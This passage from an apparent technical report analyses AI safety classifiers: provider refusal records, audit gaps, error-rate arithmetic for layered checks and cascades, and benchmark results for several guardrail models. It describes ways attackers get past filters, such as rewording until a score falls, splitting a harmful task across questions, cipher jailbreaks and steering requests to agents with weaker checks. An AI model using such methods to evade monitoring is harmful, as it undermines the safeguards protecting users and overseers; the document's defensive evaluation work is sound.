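| cyber | Requests that could enable cyber harm, such as malware development | No |
| bio | Requests that could enable biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Requests that could help to develop competing AI models | Yes |
| reasoning_extraction | Requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning in its answer | Yes |
| general_harms | Requests in other areas of the usage policy | No |
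| null | Refusals that match no named category | No |

These categories do not all concern harm. The frontier_llm category enforces a restriction in Anthropic's commercial terms. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also cited national security, because it does not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to optimise their chips. An ordinary prompt template with a "scratchpad" section for the model to fill in can trigger a reasoning_extraction refusal. Reporting the total number of refusals as "harmful requests" would therefore be wrong.

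Anthropic describes null as a normal, permanent value for the category, so developers should not expect a category to appear later. It recommends that code check the stop reason, not the category, because a program that requires a category would mishandle refusals that have none.

The information Anthropic provides about a refusal has changed quickly. An older page, *Streaming refusals*, shows only the stop reason and tells developers to write their own message for users. By June 2026 Anthropic listed three categories: cyber, bio and reasoning_extraction. The sample explanation for cyber then mentioned "violative cyber content". The current one says that the request "could enable cyber harm", which is fairer because the classifier has not established a violation. A company that charts its refusals over 2026 has to allow for these changes, since the count for a category can rise from zero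 just because Anthropic has introduced that category.

### OpenAI's error code and safety alerts

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes two situations in which the checks return the same error code, cyber_policy. Usually, the code means that suspicious activity in an organisation's traffic has exceeded a threshold and OpenAI has temporarily revoked access to the model. For organisations with zero data retention, whose content OpenAI does not keep, it can also mean that a classifier found a single request suspicious.

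An innocuous request can therefore fail because of earlier ones, possibly from a different person. If a company does not send OpenAI a separate identifier for each of its users, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation.

OpenAI's guidance on GPT-5 describes an "identifier blocked" error for individual users whom OpenAI has cut off because it is highly confident that they broke its policies. The guidance also says that OpenAI may restrict users over suspicious biology or chemistry activity. OpenAI uses a separate object, the safety alert, for agents' actions. *Retrieve a safety alert* lists four types of alert: unintended data transfer, unintended data access, unintended destructive activity and other. Each alert includes the time, the model and the IDs of the request and response. It also includes a "customer-safe" reason, but this adds no information because OpenAI derives it from the type.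 In the sample alert, the reason, "Potentially unintended data access," repeats the type.

A value of true in another field, request_paused, means that OpenAI registered a block, but OpenAI notes that this does not confirm that the response stopped. If the billing agent had been sending out customer records, the company would have to check its own logs to find out whether any had left its systems.

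### What companies use the record for

The category helps determine the next step. Anthropic recommends using another model for some categories, but for reasoning_extraction it tells developers to change the prompt. The wording at fault may be in the developer's instructions or in a tool description. If the support company had told its billing agent to write its full reasoning in every reply, customers could not get an answer by rewording their questions.

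A company also has to decide what to tell the customer. It can show Anthropic's explanation, but a customer who asked how to reset a router may be alarmed to read about cyber harm. The company would do better to write its own message for each category, plus a general one for when the category is null.

Categories also matter when users want broader access or want a mistaken block corrected. A security professional whose work keeps triggering cyber refusals can apply to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which offers classifiers that block less. Anthropic has a separate programme for the life sciences. In an appeal, identifying the specific request matters more than its category. When its checks repeatedly block benign requests, OpenAI asks the user to send the exact message they received, the model, the time, the request ID and a short description of the task.

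Splitting errors by category can reveal problems that are not visible in an overall figure. Suppose a check raises 100 flags, 90 for bio and 10 for cyber, and reviewers find that 9 of the bio flags and 8 of the cyber flags were mistakes. Overall precision is 83%, which may seem acceptable, but precision for cyber is only 20%.

Anthropic uses measurements of this kind to decide which refusals to bill for. On June 2, 2026, it stopped billing for refusals that came before any output (Anthropic, *Claude Platform*, 2026). On September 24, it resumed billing for these refusals in bio, frontier_llm and reasoning_extraction, the categories in which it measures "low volumes of false positives" (Anthropic, *Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). It says the change is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. If a classifier stops an answer after it has begun, the customer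 pays for the input and the partial output in every category.

Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million input tokens, so a 50,000-token request costs $0.20 if a classifier stops it under the bio category and nothing if it is stopped under cyber. Someone who tried 10,000 variations of that request to find one that got through would pay $2,000 under bio. A biologist also pays if the classifier stops a legitimate question by mistake.

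A classifier can also produce few false positives in a category simply because it sees few requests there. If few people ask a model about biology, the number of mistakes will be low even if the classifier wrongly flags a large share of those requests. Anthropic's billing rules give neither the number of false positives nor the rate.

### What a category does not establish

A category identifies a policy area, but it does not establish what the user intended, or even that the user broke the policy. For example, a hospital's malware analyst and a ransomware developer may both be assigned the category "cyber". Anthropic's usage policy states that encountering a block "does not by itself indicate a violation", and OpenAI attaches a similar caveat to its safety notices. Anthropic also warns that benign work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can trigger the corresponding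 categories.

In July 2026, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divided the activities Anthropic blocks into prohibited uses, such as developing ransomware, and high-risk uses that can also be legitimate. The refusal object labels both as "cyber". Adding the distinction to that object would help a support team decide whether to suspend a customer or point them to the verification programme.

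After an account sends many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may temporarily run additional checks on everything it sends to certain models. The user could then see a safety notice while asking about something unrelated.

Categories also overlap. Anthropic's usage policy lists malware under both attacks on computer systems and fraud. A request for a fake bank website that installs malware could plausibly count as cyber or general_harms, but the refusal object holds only one category, and Anthropic's documentation gives no rule for choosing. A refusal before any output is free under either category, so the choice wouldn't affect the bill. The usage policy also covers biological and chemical weapons in the same section, while the API has a category for biology and none for chemistry. A refused request about a toxin might be billed under bio but free under general_harms.

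Overlap also makes trends hard to interpret. If an update led the classifier to label more of the fake bank websites as cyber, the count for general_harms would fall even though users had not changed their behaviour. LPG and GLiGuard avoid this problem by recording every rule or harm type they find.

### What an auditor would still need

Suppose a customer complains in March that a check wrongly stopped her request in November. An auditor who had only the provider's record could answer some questions and not others:

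| Question | Anthropic's refusal object | OpenAI's safety alert |
|---|---|---|
| Which request was it? | Message ID | Request and response IDs |
| When did it happen? | No timestamp | Yes |
| Which model was involved? | Yes | Yes |
| Which policy area? | One category, or null | One of four types of action |
| What were the score and the threshold? | No | No |
| Which version of the policy and classifier? | No | No |
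| Which text triggered the flag? | No | No |

Without the score and threshold, the auditor cannot tell a borderline case from a clear one. The auditor also needs the version to establish whether the same request would still fail in March, after the provider has updated its classifier or definitions. The missing text may matter most in an agent pipeline, because the request contained the customer's message, the company's instructions, the conversation so far and perhaps two invoices from a tool, and any of these could have triggered the flag.

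The company can fill some of these gaps by storing the complete request, the time and the version of its own instructions, but it then has to protect a log full of customer data. It still cannot reconstruct the provider's score or threshold. Providers can disclose scores, as OpenAI's moderation service does for every category. If the company ran its own classifier, it could log all of this itself.

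### How much detail to disclose

Developers who want more detail argue that they cannot avoid repeating a mistake if nobody tells them what it was. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer who posts as sergeykomlev complains about a warning received after using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to build a tool that exports account records from one of the company's own systems to another. OpenAI sent the automated warning, for cyber abuse, about a day later. The developer appealed, and OpenAI upheld the warning without identifying the prompt, the relevant part of the policy or what to avoid in future. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI staff called the request for clearer information useful feedback but gave no timeline. This is only the developer's account, but without knowing what triggered the warning, the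 developer could not have shown that it was a mistake.

The argument for saying less is that the same details help people get past the filter. An attacker can submit a request, reword it and compare the results. A bare refusal shows only that the attempt failed, while a category also shows which classifier to work around. A score would help much more, because the attacker could keep any change that lowered it, say from 0.82 to 0.74, even while the request was still being blocked. The exact text that triggered the flag would show the attacker what to replace.

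Anthropic used this argument to explain why it had initially hidden its frontier_llm safeguard from users. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's statement that visible safeguards "can be probed" and therefore take time to make robust. Anthropic nevertheless called hiding the safeguard the wrong tradeoff and began to give a reason for its refusals.

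The case for withholding scores from anonymous users is much stronger than the case for withholding the policy area behind a warning. Anthropic's API already returns a category immediately with most kinds of refusal, to anyone with an account. The warning in the forum thread arrived a day after the work, too late to help much with rapid probing. Providers could also disclose more to customers whose identity and work they have verified, just as they already relax the classifiers for them.

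OpenAI may not have the details readily available. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, horiyuko157 describes a similar warning after ordinary work on web pages. A reply in that thread suggests an automated check may have mistaken the work for misuse, but adds that only a manual review could confirm the cause. If that is true of most warnings, OpenAI would have to record more about each one before it could disclose further details.

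## What calculation shows about the order and number of checks

A company that knows the error rates of its checks can calculate much of what happens when it combines or reorders them. The numbers below are illustrative unless a source is named. Each calculation depends on assumptions that often don't hold for live traffic.

### Rare violations and false alarms

Precision falls as violations become rarer, and a formula shows how fast. Let π be the share of requests that violate the policy, *R* the check's recall and *F* its false positive rate. The check correctly flags π × *R* of all requests and wrongly flags (1 − π) × *F* of them, so:

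precision = (π × *R*) / (π × *R* + (1 − π) × *F*)

Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 0.1%, or 1,000, are harmful, and its check has a recall of 90%.

| False positive rate | Harmful requests flagged | Permitted requests flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.05% | 900 | 500 | 64% |

If a person spends two minutes reviewing each flag, the first check creates 363 hours of work and the second creates 47. Better recall would barely raise the first check's precision, which would be only 9% even if the check caught all 1,000 harmful requests. For half its flags to be correct, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

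Such low rates are achievable. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic safeguard that flagged 0.05% of live requests, so the rate for permitted requests cannot have been much higher.

The share of harmful requests is often the least certain number in the formula. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for safety monitors, uses 8%, based on earlier studies of deployed systems. *StepShield* (2026) calculates that if 8.1% of cases are violations, a detector of agent misbehavior that has 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false positive rate will have a precision of about 60%. If only 0.1% of cases are violations, fewer than 2% of the same detector's flags will be correct. A company might see violations of some kind in 8% of its traffic and biological threats in far less than 0.1%, so it needs a separate estimate for each policy category.

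The formula also assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same when the traffic changes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) shows how precision varies with the mix of harmless sessions. One detector in the paper wrongly flagged 11.8% of ordinary agent sessions but 38.7% of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard to tell from attacks.

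This detector gave a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless session about 88% of the time. That measure, the area under the ROC curve, does not depend on how rare attacks are, so it does not reflect the problem. In the evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. Precision measured in such a test is a poor guide to precision in a service where anomalies are rare.

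Rarity also affects where to set the threshold. In the example of a million requests, raising recall by one percentage point catches 10 more harmful requests, while raising the false positive rate by one percentage point flags 9,990 more permitted ones. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) weighted the false positive rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate on attacks when they set thresholds in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. The right weight also depends on how much damage a missed harmful request can do, which the formula for precision leaves out.

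### Two checks that can each flag a request

Suppose two checks examine every request and either can flag it. A harmful request gets through only if both miss it. If their errors are independent, the combined miss rate is the product of the two:

combined miss rate = (1 − *R*₁) × (1 − *R*₂)

Two checks with 90% recall each would together miss 1% of harmful requests, but their false positive rates nearly add up. If each rate is 1%, the combined rate is *F*₁ + *F*₂ − *F*₁ × *F*₂, or 1.99%. In the million requests, the second check catches 90 more harmful ones but wrongly flags 9,890 more permitted ones, so precision falls from 8% to 5%.

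False positives accumulate faster in an agent pipeline because one task can pass many checks. The refund request passed six points where a check could run. If each check independently flagged 1% of legitimate requests, 5.9% of those requests would be flagged at least once. For an agent that makes 20 checked tool calls, 18% would be. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, reduces this problem by letting a single flag raise a risk score without blocking the request. Its calculation assumes that about 30% of flags lead to a block.

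Independence is the assumption most likely to fail for misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for two checks that read the same input. If *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses:

combined miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + ρ × √(*m*₁ × (1 − *m*₁) × *m*₂ × (1 − *m*₂))

If two checks each miss 10% of the cases they should catch, the share that both miss is 1% plus 9% times ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, both miss 5.5% of cases, compared with 1% if their misses were independent.

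Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, compared predictions that assume checks miss independently with results on 560 agent actions labelled for blocking. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.1% of the actions would get past both, but 5.2% did, which implies a correlation of about 0.43. A set of fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4% on its own, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the judges, close to the predicted 1.4%.

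Yang also converts such results into an equivalent number of independent checks by dividing the logarithm of the combined miss rate by the logarithm of the checks' geometric mean miss rate. The two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 independent checks by this measure. Using judges from different vendors made little difference.

A company therefore cannot choose a second check by its accuracy alone. Yang found that an extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth but caught nothing that the groups of three judges had let through. Adding fixed rules does not always help much, either. The rule layer missed 52.9% of actions involving cloud systems and related infrastructure, which the standard rules did not cover. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the checks, and somebody who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them.

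Correlation has the opposite effect on false positives. If two checks tend to flag the same harmless requests, their combined false positive rate is lower than the sum of their separate rates. With a correlation of 0.5, two rates of 1% combine to about 1.5%. Calculations from separate tests can still underestimate the combined rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated a false refusal rate of 60% for a stack of seven safeguards from their individual results, but measured 83% when they ran the whole stack. Some of those safeguards change the prompt or the model's response, so the seven do not all work on the same input.

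When either of two checks can block a request, their order hardly affects the cost. If the first check blocks 1% of traffic, the other 99% still goes through both. Putting the cheaper check first saves a little, but letting most requests skip the expensive check saves much more.

### Cascades

A cascade flags a request only if the cheap first stage escalates it and the expensive second stage then flags it too, so the recalls of the two stages multiply:

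overall recall = *R*₁ × *R*₂

Here *R*₂ is the second stage's recall on the requests it receives. False positive rates multiply in the same way.

Suppose the first stage flags 95% of harmful requests and 10% of permitted ones. The second stage checks only those flagged requests, and flags 95% of the harmful ones and 0.5% of the permitted ones. Overall recall is about 90% and the overall false positive rate is 0.05%, which gives the 64% precision in the earlier table. A first stage that blocked 10% of permitted requests would be useless by itself, but here a permitted request that it flags usually only has to go through a second check. The second stage never sees the harmful requests that the first stage misses, so even a perfect second stage could not raise overall recall above 95%.

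The average cost per request is:

cost = *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the two stages and *e* is the share of traffic escalated. If the first stage costs 1 unit, the second costs 3 and 10% of requests go on to it, the average is 1.3 units. Running the second stage on everything would cost 3. The first stage accounts for 1/1.3, or about 77%, of the cascade's cost, the same share that Cunningham and colleagues report for an Anthropic cascade with roughly these proportions.

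Halving the computation in the first stage would therefore save 38% of the total, while halving it in the second would save 12%. The first stage could add almost no computation if it used a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal values the main model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate language model.

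*CT0* (2026), which describes a cybersecurity model with a fast and a slow mode, gives the condition under which a cascade saves money. The cascade costs less than running the second stage on everything as long as *e*, the share of traffic escalated, is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of the first and second stages. If the first stage costs a third as much as the second, the company could escalate up to two thirds of its traffic before the cascade stopped saving money. A cheaper cascade can still be less accurate. On refusal detection, where CT0's fast mode was already nearly perfect, the cascade scored 14.2 points lower than the fast mode alone.

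Cascades also differ in which requests they escalate. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) distinguishes two designs:

- **Confirmation** escalates what the first stage flags, and both stages must flag a request. This is the cascade described above.
- **Screening** escalates what the first stage clears, and a flag from either stage is enough.

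Screening can recover violations that the first stage missed, but it sends most traffic to the second stage. With the costs and error rates above, it would cost about 3.7 units per request, more than the second stage alone, and would wrongly flag over 10% of permitted requests. According to the paper, an earlier implementation combined the detection figure for a screening cascade with the cost figure for a confirmation cascade, and the two figures should not be presented as results of one system.

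Kramár and colleagues apply two thresholds to a probe's score. Their system clears requests with very low scores, flags those with very high scores and sends the rest to a language model. In their tests, sending about 8% of requests to the language model gave a lower error than using either the probe or the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the language model's cost, although the margins of error overlapped.

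The formula should use the second stage's recall on the queries that the first stage escalates, not its recall on an ordinary test set. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) points out that changing a threshold alters both the number and the difficulty of the queries that reach a later stage. Harmless requests that the first stage escalates probably look more like attacks than ordinary traffic does, so the second stage may wrongly flag more of them.

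Correlated misses, by contrast, raise a confirmation cascade's recall. If each stage alone misses 10% of attacks and both miss the same 5%, the second stage catches 94% of the attacks that the first escalates, and overall recall is 85%. If the misses were independent, these figures would be 90% and 81%.

### Combining checks under a cost limit

Several papers describe ways to choose which requests get an expensive check when a company can afford it for only some of them. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) sends a fixed percentage of requests to a language model and averages its score with the activation probe's. The researchers got the best results by choosing requests with probe scores near the median, and they note that the gain depends on the two monitors' errors not being too closely correlated. Selecting around the median suits a test set with similar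 numbers of harmful and harmless examples. If only 0.1% of live requests are harmful, requests near the median are ordinary harmless ones, and the company would spend its budget checking those.

*Calibrate-Then-Delegate* (2026) lets the operator either cap the share of requests that get the expensive check and seek the best performance within that limit, or set a performance target and minimise the number of expensive checks. Both versions give a statistical guarantee with a stated probability of failure. The guarantee depends on new requests resembling the calibration data, so the operator would have to recalibrate after a new product or a wave of attacks changed its traffic.

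*SafeRoute* (2025) trains a router to choose between a classifier with 1 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. In several of its tests, the combination took about half as long as the large classifier alone and had a similar F1 score, a measure that combines precision and recall.

Choosing the checks' thresholds together can also help. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested an input filter followed by a review of selected outputs. With thresholds chosen together, the system answered 27 of 720 harmful prompts instead of 40, needed fewer output reviews and still refused 10 of 250 harmless prompts. These thresholds gave the best score the researchers observed, so the gain could be smaller on new prompts.

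### A check before or after routing

The support company can run a general check before agent routing or a specialised one after it, but the specialised check helps less if the triage agent sends a request to the wrong agent.

Let *a* be the share of harmful requests that the system routes correctly. The specialised check has recall *R*s on those and *R*o on the others, so its overall recall is:

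*a* × *R*s + (1 − *a*) × *R*o

Setting this equal to the general check's recall, *R*g, and solving for *a* gives the routing accuracy at which both checks catch the same share of violations:

*a* = (*R*g − *R*o) / (*R*s − *R*o)

If the general check catches 90%, and the specialised one catches 95% after correct routing and 40% after incorrect routing, the specialised check catches more only if routing accuracy is above about 91% (0.50/0.55). The table shows this break-even accuracy for other cases, with the general check's recall still at 90%.

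| Specialised recall after wrong routing | Specialised recall of 95% after correct routing | Specialised recall of 99% after correct routing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95% | 91% |
| 40% | 91% | 85% |
| 80% | 67% | 53% |

A company may therefore gain more by making its specialised checks work on misrouted requests than by improving them on requests in their own area. In the Agents SDK, though, a billing agent's input guardrail does not run after a handoff, so its recall on those requests would be zero.

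*Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.1% accuracy for a system that selects the applicable policy. At that accuracy, the specialised check in the main example would be just ahead, with about 91% recall. However, the *Jev-Guard* router has an advantage because the calling software specifies what kind of audit to perform. Correct routing is also harder in longer chains of agents. If a request needs two handoffs and each is independently right 95% of the time, both are right only 90% of the time, which is below the break-even point.

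Routing accuracy on ordinary requests can be misleading, because an attacker may word a request so that it goes to an agent with weaker checks. If the system routed only 60% of harmful requests correctly, the specialised check's recall would fall to 73%. The company needs to measure routing accuracy on harmful requests to use the formula.

Misrouting also creates false positives. Suppose 9% of legitimate requests go to the wrong agent, and that agent's scope check flags half of them. If 1% of the correctly routed requests are also flagged, the overall false positive rate would be about 5.4%. The company could send flagged requests back to the triage agent instead of blocking them.

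Running both checks gives a recall of about 99% in the main example if their misses are independent, but the company pays for both and their false positives add up. The company could avoid running every specialised check on every request by combining a general check for serious harm before routing with narrow checks on risky actions such as refunds.

### Repeated attempts and harm spread over several requests

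All these formulas apply to a single request, but someone who is blocked can reword the request and try again. If a check has a 90% chance of catching each attempt, independently of the others, an attacker has a 65% chance of getting at least one of ten attempts past it. If the check catches 99%, the attacker's chance is about 10% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. Real attempts are not independent. A check may keep catching slight rewordings of the same request, while an attacker who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts.

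Honest users also rephrase blocked requests, so a customer who is wrongly blocked and tries three more times may add four false positives to the log. If attackers retry more often than other users, the check also raises the base rate, which is the share of requests that are harmful.

Counting flags by account can help separate the two groups. If errors are independent and the false positive rate is 0.05%, a customer who sends 20 harmless requests has about a 1 in 21,000 chance of being flagged two or more times. But errors are not independent for a hospital's malware analyst, because the same legitimate work can trigger the check every day. A rule that suspends accounts after two flags would therefore wrongly suspend people in such jobs most often.

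An attacker can also split a harmful task into questions that are each permitted. A check that examines the questions separately could judge every one correctly and still miss the task. Reading the whole conversation helps but does not solve the problem. In tests by Kramár and colleagues, a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash each missed 8.6% of short attacks. The probe missed 26.3% of conversations that became malicious over several turns, and Gemini missed 13.5%.

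Checking whole conversations can also take more computation. If ten messages are equally long and the check processes the whole conversation again after each one, it processes the equivalent of 55 messages instead of 10, unless it can reuse earlier computation. Checking whole conversations still would not connect questions that the attacker asks in separate conversations or from different accounts.

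## Tests of guardrail classifiers on labelled text

The calculations above assume a recall and false positive rate for each check. Published figures for guardrail classifiers mostly come from tests on labelled text. Researchers collect prompts or responses, people or language models label each one as harmful or permitted, and the classifier sorts the same texts without the labels. These tests involve no agents, tools or live customers.

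### From counts to an F1 score

Most of these tests report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It can be calculated directly from counts:

F1 = 2 × *TP* / (2 × *TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

Here *TP* is the number of violations the classifier flags, *FP* the number of permitted texts it flags and *FN* the number of violations it misses. In the support company's table of 1,000 messages, these counts are 40, 19 and 10, so F1 is 80/109, or about 73%. The 931 messages that the check correctly let through don't enter the formula.

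A program that flags everything would get a respectable F1 of 67% on a test set in which half the examples are harmful. In Roblox's public test set, 892 of the 2,872 examples break a rule, so the same program would score 47%. Nandwana and colleagues report an F1 of 15.1% on that set for WildGuard, a widely used open classifier, and 3.5% for Llama Guard 3.

Some papers instead report a macro-averaged F1, which is the average of the F1 for harmful texts and the F1 for permitted ones. The support company's check would then score about 86% instead of 73%. Zaratiana and colleagues describe their scores as macro-averaged, yet nearly all their figures for WildGuard are within 0.3 points of those that other papers report simply as F1. If they used one method for GLiGuard and the other for its rivals, some of GLiGuard's apparent leads may not be real.

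### Four classifiers and where they lose

The table shows each classifier's largest lead over the best rival in its own paper, and its largest shortfall. All figures are F1 scores.

| Classifier | Largest lead | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | SafeRLHF responses: 84.5%, against 70.5% for Qwen3Guard | XSTest responses: 74.3%, against 94.7% for WildGuard |
| ExpGuard | ExpGuardTest prompts: 93.3%, against 84.4% for WildGuard | BeaverTails responses: 81.8%, against 89.9% for BeaverDam |
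| LPG | GuardSet-X: 96.9%, against 79.7% for DynaGuard-8B | PolicyGuardBench: 77.9%, against 87.8% for GPT-4o |
| Roblox Guard 1.0 | RobloxGuard-Eval: 79.6%, against 66.3% for GPT-4o | OpenAI's moderation test set: 70.3%, against 82.1% for ShieldGemma |

Three of the four have their largest lead on a test that shares a source with their training data. GLiGuard is the exception.

GLiGuard has 0.3 billion parameters, while its rivals have between 7 and 27 billion. It reads the text and the list of possible labels in a single pass instead of writing out a verdict word by word. On five sets of prompts it averaged 87.7%, compared with 89.4% for the best rival, PolyGuard. On four sets of responses it averaged 82.7%, second to Qwen3Guard's 84.1%. Without SafeRLHF, a set of model responses with harm labels, GLiGuard would lose second place and average 82.1%, well behind Qwen3Guard and WildGuard at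 about 88.5% each.

Letting a harm label override GLiGuard's main verdict raised F1 from 95.8% to 99.0% on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. On OpenAI's moderation test set, which has more borderline text, the override lowered F1 from 73.0% to 69.0%.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested in *EXPGUARD* whether classifiers recognise harm in technical language. One of their prompts asks for ways to "obscure high haircuts in asset evaluations". In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so an answer could help someone misrepresent its worth. The researchers collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts about them, and had three other language models label the results. The test set has 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law.

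ExpGuard, their 7-billion-parameter classifier, scored 93.3% on the prompts and 92.7% on the responses. WildGuard scored 84.4% and 77.4%, and Aegis-Guard-Defensive scored 87.2% on the responses. OpenAI's moderation service and Google's Perspective API both scored below 1%. These services check for categories such as hate and sexual content, so they may have applied their own policies correctly when they let a question about haircuts through.

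Training on specialised examples explains only part of ExpGuard's lead. When the researchers left those examples out, its F1 fell from 93.3% to 85.3% on prompts but only from 92.7% to 92.0% on responses, where it was still more than 14 points ahead of WildGuard. On public tests outside the three fields, the two classifiers scored similarly. ExpGuard averaged 85.7% on prompts and 78.5% on responses, compared with 84.2% and 78.8% for WildGuard.

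LPG, which receives its policy at run time, did best on GuardSet-X, where a single rule decides each example. Li and colleagues had trained it on 7,491 other examples from that dataset. DynaBench is harder, with about 14 rules per example. On the original version of DynaBench, LPG had higher accuracy than DynaGuard-4B (73.9% against 71.8%) but a lower F1 (61.3% against 69.9%).

These figures imply that, per 100 examples, DynaGuard-4B correctly flagged about 33 violations and LPG about 21, while LPG raised about 14 fewer false alarms. A company would choose DynaGuard-4B if it mainly worried about missing violations, and LPG if it worried more about blocking customers. Both models were trained on DynaBench examples, and Li and colleagues suspect that DynaGuard overfitted to them.

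Roblox Guard 1.0 is meant to adapt to category lists it has not seen, and to some extent it does. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts that was not in its training data, it scored 79.1%, higher than its rivals. But when Nandwana and colleagues removed the synthetic examples based on Roblox's policy from the training data, the model's F1 on Roblox's own test fell from 79.6% to 20.3%, even though it still received Roblox's categories with each text. A company that supplies its own categories should therefore not expect an F1 of 79.6% without training examples of its own.

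### The right verdict for the wrong reason

The scores above measure only whether a check correctly labels a text as safe or unsafe. The reasons it records must be scored separately. If a check flags 90 of 100 violations but names the right category for only 63 of them, its recall is 90% and its records are correct for 63% of the violations.

None of the four papers reports such a count, and ExpGuard outputs no category. GuardSet-X would make the count easy for LPG, since each example depends on exactly one rule.

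GLiGuard flagged a message from someone who admired mass murderers and wanted to do what they did. The benchmark labels the message safe, but Zaratiana and colleagues defend the flag. GLiGuard put the message under "hate and discrimination", though a human reviewer would probably have chosen violence. It also assigned the same category to a question about the worst part of family gatherings.

GLiGuard can assign several harm types to one text, but GPT-4.1 assigned only one to each unsafe example in GLiGuard's training data. GLiGuard was therefore not trained on any text labelled as, for example, both a privacy violation and fraud. A company that relies on multiple labels has to run its own tests of how well GLiGuard assigns them.

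A check can also react to how a request is disguised. Choi and colleagues rewrote harmful requests with jailbreak techniques such as ciphers, and some classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, then flagged more of them than before. The researchers suspect that these classifiers had missed the harm in the original wording and were detecting the disguise. If so, a higher detection rate on disguised requests does not show that a classifier understands the policy. DynaGuard-8B kept most of its verdicts after the relevant rule was deleted, which also suggests that a classifier can reach verdicts without understanding the policy.

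### When the labels depend on the policy

NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard shows how much one decision about labels can matter. Its training data includes a "needs caution" label for ambiguous text. The defensive version treats that label as unsafe and the permissive version treats it as safe. Choi and colleagues tested both:

| Test set (prompts) | Defensive version | Permissive version |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuardTest | 82.9% | 70.5% |
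| HarmBench | 77.7% | 70.5% |
| OpenAI's moderation test set | 67.5% | 74.7% |
| Average of six public sets | 75.5% | 75.1% |

The versions have nearly equal averages, but which one scores higher can change from test to test. A company cannot tell from the averages which version suits its policy.

The same question arises when scoring a classifier with three verdicts, such as Qwen3Guard, because the tests accept only two. Suppose a test has 100 violations and 100 permitted texts. The classifier calls 70 of the violations and 2 of the permitted texts unsafe, and another 20 violations and 18 permitted texts controversial. If "controversial" counts as unsafe, F1 is 86% and the false positive rate is 20%. If it counts as safe, F1 falls only to 81%, but the false positive rate falls to 2%.

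Some labels look wrong under any policy. Zaratiana and colleagues reviewed a sample of GLiGuard's apparent errors and found a request for a hit man labelled safe and a request for the driving licence number of Frodo Baggins, a fictional hobbit, labelled unsafe. They examined only cases where GLiGuard disagreed with the label, so they would have missed any wrong labels that had raised its score.

Other labels depend on missing context. The message "Are you doing well today?" is labelled unsafe because annotators judged the whole conversation it came from, but the classifier received only that line. Support conversations contain many such messages, so the company should test a classifier with the same amount of context it will have in the pipeline.

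Expert review reduces these problems but does not remove them. Three policy experts labelled each response in Roblox's test set, and a label counted only if two agreed. Nandwana and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with experts' labels and found that GPT-4o caught 90.4% of violations and wrongly flagged 9.3% of permitted texts. When a language model of that quality provides the labels, a difference of one or two points between classifiers may not show which is better.

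For ExpGuardTest, experts checked only the finance examples. They agreed very closely with the language models' labels, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.89 for prompts and 0.98 for responses. But the experts were revising existing labels, which probably made agreement more likely than if they had labelled the text from scratch. The researchers had also discarded examples for which all three labelling models chose different categories, so some of the most ambiguous cases are missing from the test.

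### New subjects, languages and long prompts

A classifier's score can fall much more when the policy changes than when the subject does. On responses, WildGuard had an F1 score of 75.8% on its own test set and 77.4% on ExpGuard's finance, medicine and law examples, so the technical vocabulary did not lower its overall score, although it scored only 62.8% on the medical responses. It scored 15.1% on Roblox's set, which includes rules that a general safety classifier has little reason to enforce, such as those about political figures and directing users to other sites. The comparison is rough, because F1 also depends on the share of harmful examples in each set.

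ExpGuard's data is entirely in English, and Choi and colleagues leave other languages to future work. Its scores therefore don't measure how well it would classify a customer's messages in Korean.

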